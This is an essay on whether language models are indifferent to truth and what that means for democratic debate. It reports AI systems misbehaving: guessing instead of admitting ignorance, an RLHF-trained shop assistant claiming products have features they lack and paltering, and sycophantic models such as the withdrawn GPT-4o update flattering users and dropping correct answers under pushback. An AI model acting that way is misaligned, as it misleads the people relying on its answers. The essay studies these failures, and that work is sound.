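In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why language models often guess instead of admitting that they don't know. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, and none was in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

Part of their explanation concerns pre-training. Even if every sentence in the training text were true, they prove, a model that learns the text's statistics well would still produce some falsehoods. The proof connects writing statements to sorting them. Suppose *E* is the set of plausible false statements and *V* the set of valid ones. Someone uses the model as a sorter by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and tests this on an even mix of valid statements and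 random false ones. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 comes from adding two kinds of sorting mistake. If a fraction *f* of the false statements pass as valid, each one makes up more than 1/|*E*| of the model's output, where |*E*| is the number of false statements, so together they make up at least *f* of the output. If the valid statements that fail to pass make up a fraction *g* of the training text, then about *g* of a calibrated model's output consists of statements to which it assigns low probability. Few of those can be valid if false statements far outnumber valid ones. Errors therefore make up at least about *f* + *g* of the output. The share of test statements sorted wrongly is (*f* + *g*)/2, because valid and false statements each make up half the test.

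Birthdays are a good example because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern helps a model guess. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pre-training should be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because many texts mention it. A water levy described in only one council notice is more like an obscure person's birthday, so a model would probably get it wrong without a search.

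An assistant doesn't have to answer every question. A program could reply "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list and never make an error. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points if it guesses and none if it replies "I don't know", so guessing always has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

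They propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. A test could ask it to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, give one point for each correct answer, and take away nine for each error. A guess at 60% confidence would then score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points, while an answer at 95% would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points. Admitting ignorance still scores zero, so it is the better choice only when confidence is below 90%.

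Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams. Such a student usually has some idea of how unsure she is, but the marking scheme gives her no reason to show it. The argument concerns incentives, so it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from test scores and how much from other parts of training. But it weakens the claim that models invent things simply because they are built to predict text, since different scoring could make the same kind of system decline to answer.

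### Motive or estimate

Landes (2025) writes in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that "there's nothing there to do the caring," and he is probably right. If indifference to truth means having no motive to be accurate, current models are very likely indifferent. But they would be indifferent in this sense whether they were right 20% or 99% of the time, with or without a web search, and under any marking scheme. Knowing that a model is indifferent therefore doesn't help a resident decide whether to rely on an assistant's answer about the levy.

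Landes himself gives a reason to want more than this. Suppose a friend always understates how much he sleeps. If he claims to have slept three hours, a listener who knows his habit learns that he slept longer. If he has no idea and just picks a low number, the listener learns nothing. Landes thinks a model is bullshitting even when it correctly names the capital of Canada, because it doesn't care about the answer. But its answer, unlike the friend's random number, is excellent evidence of what the capital is, so a model can lack a motive and still provide information.

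Indifference can still be defined by whether a model's claims follow its own estimate of the truth. Stokke and Fallis's test varies what a speaker believes. For a model, researchers can replace the belief with an estimate read from the model's probabilities or hidden states. A model is indifferent to the truth of a claim, in this sense, to the extent that it would make the claim just as readily and confidently if it put the claim's probability at 30% instead of 95%. This indifference can vary by degree and topic, and the definition doesn't require deciding whether the model has a mind. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) turns a similar idea into a score called the Bullshit Index.

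A model whose claims follow its estimate of what is true can still be wrong. It may have learned from a false newspaper report that the levy is $900 a year, rate this figure as almost certain, and state it without qualification. That is closer to the café owner's honest error than to the candidate's indifference, but the resident is still misinformed. The model's claims track the truth only if its estimate also follows the facts, and here a search that finds the council's notice would help.

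Suppose two assistants each assign a 40% probability to the levy being $90. One states the figure without qualification, just as it would at 95%. The other gives $90 as its best guess and tells the resident to check with the council. Both are equally uncertain about the levy and neither cares about the truth, but only the first is indifferent to truth in the sense that matters to the resident.

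## Why speakers who do not care about truth make reasoned debate hard

If an assistant misstates the levy to one resident, she may vote based on a wrong figure. Philosophers who write about indifference to truth have the wider worry that indifferent speakers damage the exchange of reasons itself, even for people who never believe them. They mostly had politicians in mind, but Coeckelbergh extended the worry to language models in the 2025 paper.

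### From a disagreement about a tax to a contest of rhetoric

The political philosopher Michael Blake, writing in The Conversation in 2018, argues that two people who disagree about what a tax would do and whether it is fair can still debate usefully if both accept that evidence about its effects will eventually come in and that both will be able to see it. Each takes a risk, because a new fact could ruin her case. Someone who can speak without regard for the truth, and without consequences, takes no such risk and can rely on whichever facts are most reassuring.

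Frankfurt compares such speakers with liars. A liar and an honest person are on opposite sides of the same game, he writes, because both respond to the facts as they understand them. The bullshitter pays no attention to the facts at all, which makes bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". Coeckelbergh describes where this could end for a democracy. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

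1. People who disagree can reason together only if they accept that facts could count against what they say.
2. Speakers who are indifferent to truth do not accept this.
3. Their claims are therefore no evidence of anything, and refuting them changes nothing.
4. When there are many such speakers, listeners stop treating claims as evidence and read them as declarations of allegiance.
5. Whoever has the best rhetoric then wins.

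Blake illustrates the move from evidence to allegiance with Donald Trump's claim that he saw thousands of American Muslims cheering the fall of the World Trade Center. Trump kept repeating the claim long after it had been proved false, and defended it by asking why such cheering wouldn't have taken place. Blake thinks the claim mainly expressed a moral outlook in which Muslims are suspect Americans. Data can settle a dispute about a tax but can't refute a moral outlook, and Blake notes that conflicts between such outlooks have historically been among the most violent. *Michael Patrick Lynch Warns* (Shaliakhina, 2026), a review of Lynch's book *On Truth in Politics*, likewise describes public discourse as increasingly shaped by party commitments and political identity.

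Coeckelbergh lists five risks that language models pose to truth in politics, and only one of them is indifference. Models can produce false statements, by accident or because a campaign wants them to. They can add to a general confusion in which people can no longer tell what is true. They can help isolate people in groups that hear only their own side. They can spread the attitude that truth doesn't matter. They can also give answers that are true but out of date, because they draw on old texts and increasingly on other models' output. An assistant might accurately describe what the town thought about water charges ten years ago but miss what residents think now.

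Coeckelbergh's fourth risk is that people stop caring about truth. If nobody cares about a shared truth, people can't agree on which matters concern them all, and every political claim is as good as any other. Demagogues then do well, with AI's help if they need it. Coeckelbergh sums up the result as "The best bullshitter wins." He suggests that people might pick up this attitude from machines that also seem not to care about truth, but he cites no study showing that this has happened.

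### How much one claim is worth

A numerical example shows how some speakers' worthless claims could lead listeners to discount everyone's. Suppose a resident has no idea whether the levy would eliminate jobs in the town, so she puts the probability at 50%. When a tax will eliminate jobs, careful speakers say so 80% of the time, and when it won't, they wrongly say it will 20% of the time. Indifferent speakers say it will half the time in both cases, depending on what suits them.

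If everyone is careful, then across 100 taxes that would cost jobs and 100 that wouldn't, the resident hears the claim 80 times about the first group and 20 times about the second. Since 80 of those 100 claims are right, hearing one should raise her estimate to 80%. If half the speakers are indifferent and she can't tell which, she hears the claim 65 times about the harmful taxes (the average of 80 and 50) and 35 times about the harmless ones, so her estimate rises only to 65%. In general, if a share *s* of the speakers are indifferent,

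her estimate after one claim = 0.8 × (1 − *s*) + 0.5 × *s* = 0.8 − 0.3*s*

She can make up for the loss by listening to more people, but this quickly becomes a lot of work:

| Share of indifferent speakers | Her estimate after one claim | Speakers who must agree before she reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 65% | 3 |
| 90% | 53% | 12 |

The last column assumes that the speakers make up their minds independently and that nobody contradicts them.

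The careful speakers are as accurate in the bottom row as in the top one. One speaker in ten still deserves 80% confidence, but the resident doesn't know which one, so she discounts them all. She gives an accountant who has read the council's estimates no more credit than a candidate who wants applause. If speakers' party loyalties also predict what they will say much better than the facts do, she can reasonably treat "this will cost jobs" mainly as a sign of which party the speaker supports. So the argument's fourth premise is plausible when indifferent speakers are common and hard to recognise.

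In a small town, indifferent speakers may be fairly easy to recognise. The resident knows that the council's finance officer has to produce figures and that the candidate doesn't. If she can pick out a careful speaker, that person's word takes her back to 80%, however many indifferent people are talking. Bylines, letterheads and reputations help her do this. The damage therefore depends on both how many indifferent speakers there are and how well they pass for careful ones.

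The same arithmetic doesn't support Frankfurt's view that indifference is worse than lying. Suppose half the speakers are careful and the other half are liars who know just as much but always say the opposite of what they believe. The liars claim job losses for 20% of the harmful taxes and 80% of the harmless ones. The resident hears the claim 50 times about each group, so she learns nothing from it. The same number of indifferent speakers would have left her at 65%. A liar she has identified is useful, since she can believe the reverse of what he says. But a well-informed liar she hasn't identified does more damage per claim than an indifferent speaker.

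Frankfurt has other reasons for his ranking. A liar has to fit a particular falsehood among the truths around it, while a bullshitter is prepared to fake the context as well. Frankfurt says this freedom doesn't necessarily make bullshitting easier than lying, but it may make it faster, in which case there would be more bullshit than lies. He also thinks that someone who bullshits too often may lose the habit of attending to how things are, which a liar has to keep. That would be serious if it happened to many citizens, but it is a psychological claim that Frankfurt reaches by reflecting on what lying involves.

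### Accuracy without a motive

The argument is weakest where it infers the value of what a speaker says from her attitude to truth. In the arithmetic above, the indifferent speakers were useless because they made the claim equally often whether it was true or false, and the calculation didn't include their motives.

A source with no motive can still be informative, as a railway departure board is. Suppose the town has such a source, and for 90% of the taxes that will cost jobs and 10% of those that won't, it produces the claim that the tax will cost jobs. One such claim would raise the resident's confidence that a tax will cost jobs from 50% to 90%, more than a careful speaker's claim would. If half the sources in town were careful people and half were like this one, a single claim would raise her confidence to 85%, even if she couldn't tell them apart.

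We can usually infer that people who don't care about the truth have a poor record of accuracy, because getting the facts about a levy right takes effort. But Frankfurt allows that the bullshitter pays attention to the facts when they affect whether he will get away with what he says. With a departure board or a computer program, other people have already made the effort, so we can infer very little about its accuracy from its lack of concern for the truth.

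Refuting such speakers can change what listeners believe even if it does not change the speakers, so the claim that it changes nothing is also only partly right. In *Expert* (Knigge, 2016), an interview for the German broadcaster DW during that year's presidential campaign, Frankfurt said that Hillary Clinton was generally embarrassed when caught in a lie, while Trump merely repeated his. If the finance officer corrects the candidate at a public meeting, the candidate may use the line again the next day, but some of the people who heard the exchange will stop repeating it. The correction does much less good if the candidate made his claim to each household separately.

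### Partisans who never back down

The first premise requires each debater to accept that facts could count against her, though some institutions work without this. A barrister doesn't give up her client's case because of an awkward fact, but her opponent has every reason to find that fact, and she then has to respond to it. The outcome of a trial can therefore depend on the evidence even if neither advocate would change her position because of it.

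A distinction in Chrisman's *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* helps explain the difficulty. Expressive sincerity means really thinking what one says. Discursive integrity means taking responsibility for what one says, by defending it when others disagree or modifying it if their objections are good. A persistent devil's advocate lacks sincerity but can have integrity, and considering her arguments may help a group decide better. A sincere person who answers every objection with "it's just my opinion" gives others no reasons to assess.

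Chrisman thinks political culture focuses too much on sincerity. One reason is that people often have no settled view to be sincere about. For example, many people say that eating meat causes animals extreme suffering but keep eating it, so it is hard to say what they really believe. Another reason is that hearing someone's sincere opinion on a controversial policy gives others little reason to adopt it, since they can easily find someone who sincerely thinks the opposite. Hearing the speaker's reasons and seeing how the speaker handles objections helps them more.

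This suggests a better first premise, which is that debaters must be able to defend what they say. The council candidate still fails to meet it, since he can't give any figures if someone asks for them. But the new premise doesn't require anyone to judge his motives, and it allows partisans to argue hard as long as they reply when challenged.

Courts can hold people to this standard because they have rules and someone to enforce them. Heath (2021), in *Post-deliberative Democracy*, doubts that general public debate has anything comparable. He argues that opposing sides' distortions may make each other worse just as easily as they may cancel out, the result some theorists hope for. His reason is that people in any contest look for ways to exploit the rules, and rivals soon copy the ones that work. For example, television interviewers rarely have time to follow up a question, and politicians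 learned that they could respond with a prepared line. Nearly all of them now do this, so viewers cannot tell which claims are supported.

Many of these tactics don't require a false statement, so fact-checking can miss them. Heath says that Canadians regularly name health care as their most important issue but see little difference in how the parties would run it. The parties therefore have few votes to gain by discussing waiting times or costs. Instead, they argue about safe injection sites for drug users, where they do differ, although the issue matters little to most Canadians' health.

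Heath also describes a case in which very few people did great damage. In 2011 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a prize for reassembling five shredded documents. Thousands of people joined a University of California San Diego team that let the public work on the puzzle online. The team was in second place when somebody began to pull finished sections apart, pile pieces on top of one another and drag them to the edges of the board. Hundreds of users gave up and the team lost. Years later, researchers studied the project's logs and found that two people had done almost all the damage, one of them a member of the winning team.

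This is a reason to worry despite the earlier arithmetic, in which the resident's estimate after a single claim falls only from 80% to 77% if one speaker in ten is indifferent. But the attackers in the puzzle could undo correct work, while a false rumour about the levy does not remove the council's notice. A small group can do most harm to a debate by using up people's attention. Heath cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts in a single year, most of which seem to have changed the subject rather than argued for the party's position.

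Heath concludes that open public deliberation on matters of general concern has become impossible, and that democracies should design institutions that rely on it less. That seems too strong, since townspeople still argue about levies and sometimes change their minds. But he makes clear that deliberation can be damaged even when the public still cares, since thousands of people still wanted to solve the puzzle.

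### How much indifference there was already

Even without language models, many people in public debate have good reason not to check what they say. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a resident gains little by spending an evening reading the council's accounts. She may still feel pressure to have an opinion when her friends discuss local taxes. A candidate can win more support with a good line than with a week of research, and a website can produce a startling headline faster than an accurate one. Each of them saves time or effort, but leaves everyone else with poorer information.

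The table above suggests that new indifferent speakers do most harm to a debate that is already full of them. When the indifferent share rises from none to half, the resident needs two more people to agree before she can be 80% confident, and when it rises from half to 90%, she needs another nine.

Nobody knows how large the share is. In the DW interview, Frankfurt said he suspected there was more bullshit in the 2016 campaign than in earlier ones, but he didn't know because such things are hard to measure.

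In *The Politics of Post-Truth*, Hannon doubts that indifference to truth explains much about voters. Most seem to believe their political views sincerely, and many find them so obvious that disagreement puzzles them. But in one poll, one in seven Americans said that Barack Obama was the antichrist, and Hannon thinks many people who say such things are cheering for their side and don't mean them literally. It is unclear how often voters do this, but even those who do usually have strong political convictions.

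People can also disagree about facts while caring a great deal about them. Hannon retells an example about Briana, who lives in a rural area where environmental rules would threaten the few jobs available. Since a mistake would badly hurt her community, it makes sense for her to want stronger proof of climate change than a scientist whose neighbours face no such loss does. Other people rely on poor sources for much the same reasons that better-informed people rely on good ones. Both groups trust their sources and can't check everything.

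Hannon mainly objects to the accusation itself. Someone who says that her opponents no longer care about the truth gives herself a reason not to listen to them. Suppose every speaker on the other side is careful, but the resident believes that 90% of them are indifferent to the truth. When she hears a claim from one of them, her confidence in it should rise to 80%, but it rises to only 53%. A false belief that others are indifferent can therefore do the same damage as real indifference, and some essays about bullshit in politics may have contributed to this damage.

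This is a good reason for caution about ordinary citizens, but it applies less to campaign staff, people paid to post online, and websites that make money from clicks. Hannon accepts that many of Trump's unfounded claims probably count as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

### Theories of democracy that ask for less

Voters who want to remove a bad council have to find out what it did. If a claim about its record moves their confidence only from 50% to 53%, they are close to choosing at random. This is a problem even for a follower of Schumpeter, who could otherwise accept the whole argument without much alarm, because people who only choose between rival leaders don't need to reason together.

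The liberal philosopher John Rawls might also seem to ask for less. He held that when citizens decide fundamental political questions, they should offer one another public reasons, which all reasonable citizens can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. He also wrote that his political conception of justice "does without the concept of truth". Joshua Cohen and David Estlund took this to exclude appeals to truth from public reasoning. If they are right, a speaker who is indifferent to truth might not be breaking any of Rawls's rules.

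Weithman (2025), in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*, argues that they misread Rawls. In the passages they cite, Rawls is describing how he presents his own theory. He calls it reasonable rather than true so that people who disagree about whether moral principles can be true may still accept it. He doesn't impose this restraint on citizens arguing about facts. On designing a constitution, which depends on history and on how institutions work, Rawls writes that "of course, here the concept of truth applies."

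Weithman seems to be right about this. If someone defends a higher capital gains tax by saying it would reduce inequality, it matters whether the tax would do that. As Weithman points out, well-confirmed scientific findings carry weight in a debate because people have good grounds for thinking them true. Even a ban on the word "true" wouldn't excuse indifference to truth. A resident who says "the old pipes leach lead" hasn't used the word, but she should still withdraw the claim if tests show they don't.

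Liberal theorists have paid more attention to moral principles than to facts. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, says they have tended to assume that facts matter less to people than moral beliefs do, or that experts can easily settle factual disputes. Public disputes over science make both assumptions harder to defend. *Motive Matters* argues that insincerity and hypocrisy gravely threaten Rawls's account of what makes a liberal democracy legitimate. Chrisman would probably worry less about insincerity than about whether people were willing to answer objections.

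### What carries over from people to models

Chrisman's standard suits assistants better than a test of sincerity does, because we can apply it without deciding whether they believe anything. An assistant can give reasons when a resident challenges its figure for the levy, and it can correct itself when she pastes in the council's notice. But taking responsibility for a claim also involves having something to lose. Chrisman cites the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that anyone who asserts something becomes liable to a social penalty if it proves false. Such a penalty has little hold on an assistant, which has no reputation among the neighbours and feels no embarrassment.

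The correction also applies only to that conversation. It doesn't change the model itself, so a neighbour may later get the same wrong figure. The developer can fix an error for everyone at once, which no one can do for a rumour, but first has to learn of it.

Indifference to truth is a weaker reason to dismiss an assistant's claims as worthless than it is to dismiss a person's. How much an assistant's statement about the levy is worth depends on how accurate the assistant has been, which will vary with the subject and with whether it looks things up.

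People are also unlikely to hear an assistant's answer as a declaration of allegiance if they don't think it has a side. They may instead trust it too much. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, most people who used AI for news trusted the answers. A resident who treats every source as careful ends up 80% confident even when a source's claims justify only 53%, and she votes with that excess confidence. Model-written text that passes for the work of residents fits the original argument more closely. If people know that such letters are common but can't identify them, they have reason to discount the genuine ones too.

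Whatever a model's motives, if it advises a large part of an electorate, voters' errors also stop being independent, and Condorcet's theorem no longer applies. Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the pipes need replacing, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if they judge independently, but only 60% of the time if they all copy an adviser who is no better than they are.

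Copying does harm even when only a minority of residents do it. With 10 residents copying the adviser and 91 judging for themselves, the majority is right about 92% of the time. With 20 copying, this falls to about 73%, and with 30 to about 61%, hardly better than if everyone had copied. Independent voters who are right 60% of the time split 60 to 40, so the correct side leads by only a fifth of their number. When the adviser is wrong, a group of copiers larger than that lead can usually overturn it. In a large electorate, copiers outnumber the lead once they make up about one-sixth of voters.

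Few voters seem to rely on assistants to that extent. In Pew's October survey, about 3% of American adults wanted voting suggestions from a chatbot. If 3 of the 101 residents copied the adviser, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Real voters were never fully independent, since many read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. Copying can also improve the result, because an adviser that was right 99% of the time would do better than the 101 residents judging for themselves, whether or not it cared about the truth.

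Finally, rhetoric can win even when no speaker has chosen it over truth. Heath describes how websites give the same article a dozen or more headlines, show them to different readers, and gradually drop those that attract fewer clicks. The surviving headline often misrepresents the story, because the most accurate wording seldom attracts the most clicks. This can happen even if the writer of each headline tried to be fair, because the process selects only for clicks and would keep a false headline as readily as a true one.

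## How training for user approval loosens the tie between claims and facts

Developers tune assistants with a method somewhat like those headline tests, using people's ratings of answers instead of clicks. Ratings, like clicks, can reward false claims as readily as true ones. How often this happens depends on what the raters can check, what they want to hear, and which other signals the developer uses.

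### How ratings shape an assistant

RLHF starts with comparisons. The assistant writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then in the usual version

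probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% of raters will choose A.

The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many times without a person rating each answer. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the starting version, because the assistant can otherwise start producing strange text that happens to score well.

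Truth affects RLHF only through the raters. If they notice an arithmetic error and mark it down, the training makes the assistant more accurate. But a rater with two minutes to compare two answers about job losses in a distant town can't check either, so she may choose the one that sounds more confident. And a resident who hopes to defeat the $90-a-year levy may know the price and still dislike an answer that calls it normal.

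Even a slight lean in the ratings can have a large effect. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer a pleasing answer and 40 prefer an accurate one. The formula then puts the pleasing answer's score about 0.41 higher. If training runs to its theoretical limit,

odds of the pleasing answer after training = odds before × e^(*d*/*β*)

where *β* is the weight of the penalty. With even odds at the start and a *β* of 0.1, the assistant ends up giving the pleasing answer 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the other one. In practice, developers stop earlier and combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety among them, as well as whether users like the answer.

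### Two voters who both feel informed

Suppose Maria hopes the levy will pass and David hopes it will fail. Before the vote, each asks the same assistant the same 100 factual questions, such as whether the old pipes leach lead. The true answer supports the levy on 50 questions and counts against it on the other 50. In 90% of cases, the assistant gives each voter the answer they hope for, regardless of the facts.

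Maria hears that the facts favour the levy on 45 of the 50 questions where they do, and on 45 of the 50 where they don't. Only half of her 90 welcome answers are therefore right, and only half of her 10 unwelcome ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same is true of David, with the sides reversed. But both have received 100 clear answers that mostly confirm what they suspected, so they probably feel well informed.

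If the random variation in Maria's answers is independent of the variation in David's, they will hear opposite things on about 82 of the 100 questions. If they also trust the assistant as much as the careful speaker whose word raised a resident's confidence from 50% to 80%, then after a typical question Maria will be 80% confident that the facts favour the levy and David will be 20% confident. Although neither has learned anything, their confidence levels, which started out equal, are now 60 points apart.

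This would be hard to notice from outside. Someone who pooled all 200 answers would find that half favoured the levy, so the assistant would pass a simple test for political bias. To find the problem, a researcher would have to pose as users with opposite hopes, ask the same question each time, and compare the answers.

### A shop assistant that learned to say yes

*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley, tested how training for approval affects an assistant's claims. The assistant works for an online shop and sees a list of features for three products, while the customer sees only the prices. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television. Each of the 1,200 scenarios had three versions, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the list.

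The test used two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. Another language model recorded what the assistant claimed in each answer. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's list showed | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
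| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

If a customer thinks the product is as likely to have the feature as not, a "yes" from the original Llama 3 should raise her confidence that it does to 88%. After the training, a "yes" should raise it to only 59%. A "no" remained excellent evidence that the feature was missing, because the trained model almost never denied a feature that was there. This made the assistant more useful than Maria and David's, whose answers were worthless whether welcome or not, although a customer would rarely hear a "no".

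The models might have lost track of which products had which features. To test this, Liang and colleagues compared each claim with the model's own estimate, using their Bullshit Index. They asked the model separately whether the product had the feature and read off the probability it gave to "yes". The index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims:

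Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

*r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *μ*₁ is the average probability for statements the model claims are true, *μ*₀ is the average for those it claims are false, *σ* is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true.

For example, suppose a model rates half of a set of statements 90% likely to be true and the other half 10% likely. If it affirms 90% of the likely statements and 10% of the unlikely ones, *μ*₁ is 0.82, *μ*₀ is 0.18, *σ* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5, so the correlation is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If it affirms 90% of both groups, *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are equal and the index is 1. A lying model that affirmed 10% of the likely statements and 90% of the unlikely ones would also score 0.2, because its claims would still depend on its estimates, but *r* would be negative instead of positive.

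After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285, more than a quarter of its range. A separate measure of how strongly claims depended on the product list, also on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less committed to reporting the information they had, and didn't become much more confused about the products. In the terms used earlier for speakers, the training made the models more indifferent to truth as well as worse at tracking it. This conclusion assumes that the multiple-choice probabilities fairly reflect the model's estimate, and the researchers acknowledge that they may miss some of its uncertainty.

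Four ways of misleading customers also became more common in the paper's shopping test. Paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%. More than 80% of answers now received the top satisfaction rating, a rise of 48%.

Paltering also became the most harmful of the four. The researchers estimated how much each form reduced the value customers got from their purchases. With training, the loss from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims went only from 0.58 to 0.53. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The original model correctly named one that cost $302. The trained model recommended a $268 vacuum as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", although its list didn't give that machine's filter type. It called the $302 vacuum "also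 a great option" but didn't say that it definitely had the filter.

Popular assistants use much larger models and more varied signals, so these numbers don't apply to them. The training rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could find out what they had bought, which is why one proposed remedy collects ratings later. When 1,200 people judged sample answers, they disagreed about what counts as each form of misleading speech, with agreement ranging from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time, and always matched it when at least 80% of the raters agreed. The figures in the table are more reliable than the counts of the four forms, because the judge only had to check whether the assistant had said that the product had the feature.

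### Vague answers about politics

On a set of political prompts, RLHF had much smaller effects on the Llama 3 model. Weasel words rose by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and paltering and unverified claims by about 4% each.

The paper also tested five larger models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on political opinions and conspiracy theories. Weasel words were by far the most common of the four forms. They appeared in 36% of Claude's answers about political opinions and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's. They also appeared in 91% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to bad-faith prompts about conspiracy theories.

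Some of this vagueness may be good practice. The judge looked for qualifiers such as "some", "many" and "could", which an even-handed answer about capital punishment can hardly avoid. A vague answer about whether a conspiracy happened is harder to defend, because the evidence usually supports one answer. Raters agreed least about vagueness, with an agreement score of 0.03. The researchers had no versions of these five models from before RLHF, so the results don't show that training for approval caused the vagueness.

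Adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to the prompt raised paltering by Llama-3.3-70b from 0% to 19% and empty rhetoric from 4% to 36%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made unverified claims in 54% of its answers. The models also misled more on non-political tasks when they had to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A campaign's chatbot would be in a similar position when a voter asked it for advice.

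### The update OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of the facts. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in five commercial assistants. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), their work showed that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, which suggested that RLHF was to blame for sycophancy.

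On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

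The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish separate tests of each change, so the case fits the theory about approval but doesn't show how much the new signal contributed.

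OpenAI's own checks had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to detect sycophancy, since users are likely to approve of a model that flatters them. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

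### Ratings may not be the main source

Three studies from late 2026 challenge the view that human ratings cause most sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three families of small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. In one test, they gave each model a user's background and opinions, then asked which of two positions it supported on politics, philosophy or language research. After pre-training alone, the models agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choice. The rate was 80% to 92% after training on examples of good answers, and 92% to 94% in the finished models.

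Across this and two other tests, training on people's preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. So most of the sycophancy in these models was there before that training. Ratings could still be an indirect cause, though. OpenAI says it takes example answers from people or existing models, and an existing model that learned to please raters could pass the habit on through its examples.

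The ratings lean towards agreement only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three collections of human choices. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer 52% to 59% of the time. Much of this was harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. But when users made invalid moral or personal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. For the same kinds of claims, raters in a collection designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

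These results weaken the idea that people simply reward flattery. But a 59% to 41% split is close to the 60 to 40 split in the example above, which training could turn into near-certainty. How far training goes in that direction depends on the penalty and on the developer's other signals. The kind of rater matters too. Chatbot Arena's voters choose the answer they like best, much as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down.

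"Sycophancy" may also cover two different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how strongly a model favoured its own answer over a wrong one before a user suggested the wrong one. If a model gives 80% probability to the right answer and 10% to the wrong one, the right answer leads by 8 to 1. A remark that makes the wrong answer four times as likely relative to the right one cuts that lead to 2 to 1, so the model doesn't change its answer. The same remark would overturn a lead of 60% to 30%. Studies that only count changed answers can therefore mistake a model that started with a large lead for one that the user's remark didn't affect.

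In all five model families, a claim placed before the question already influenced the answers of the pre-trained versions, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable source's. Some of this is sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence. The tendency to give in to a user's objection mostly appeared after further training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained versions largely kept their answers, while every further-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its pre-trained version did.

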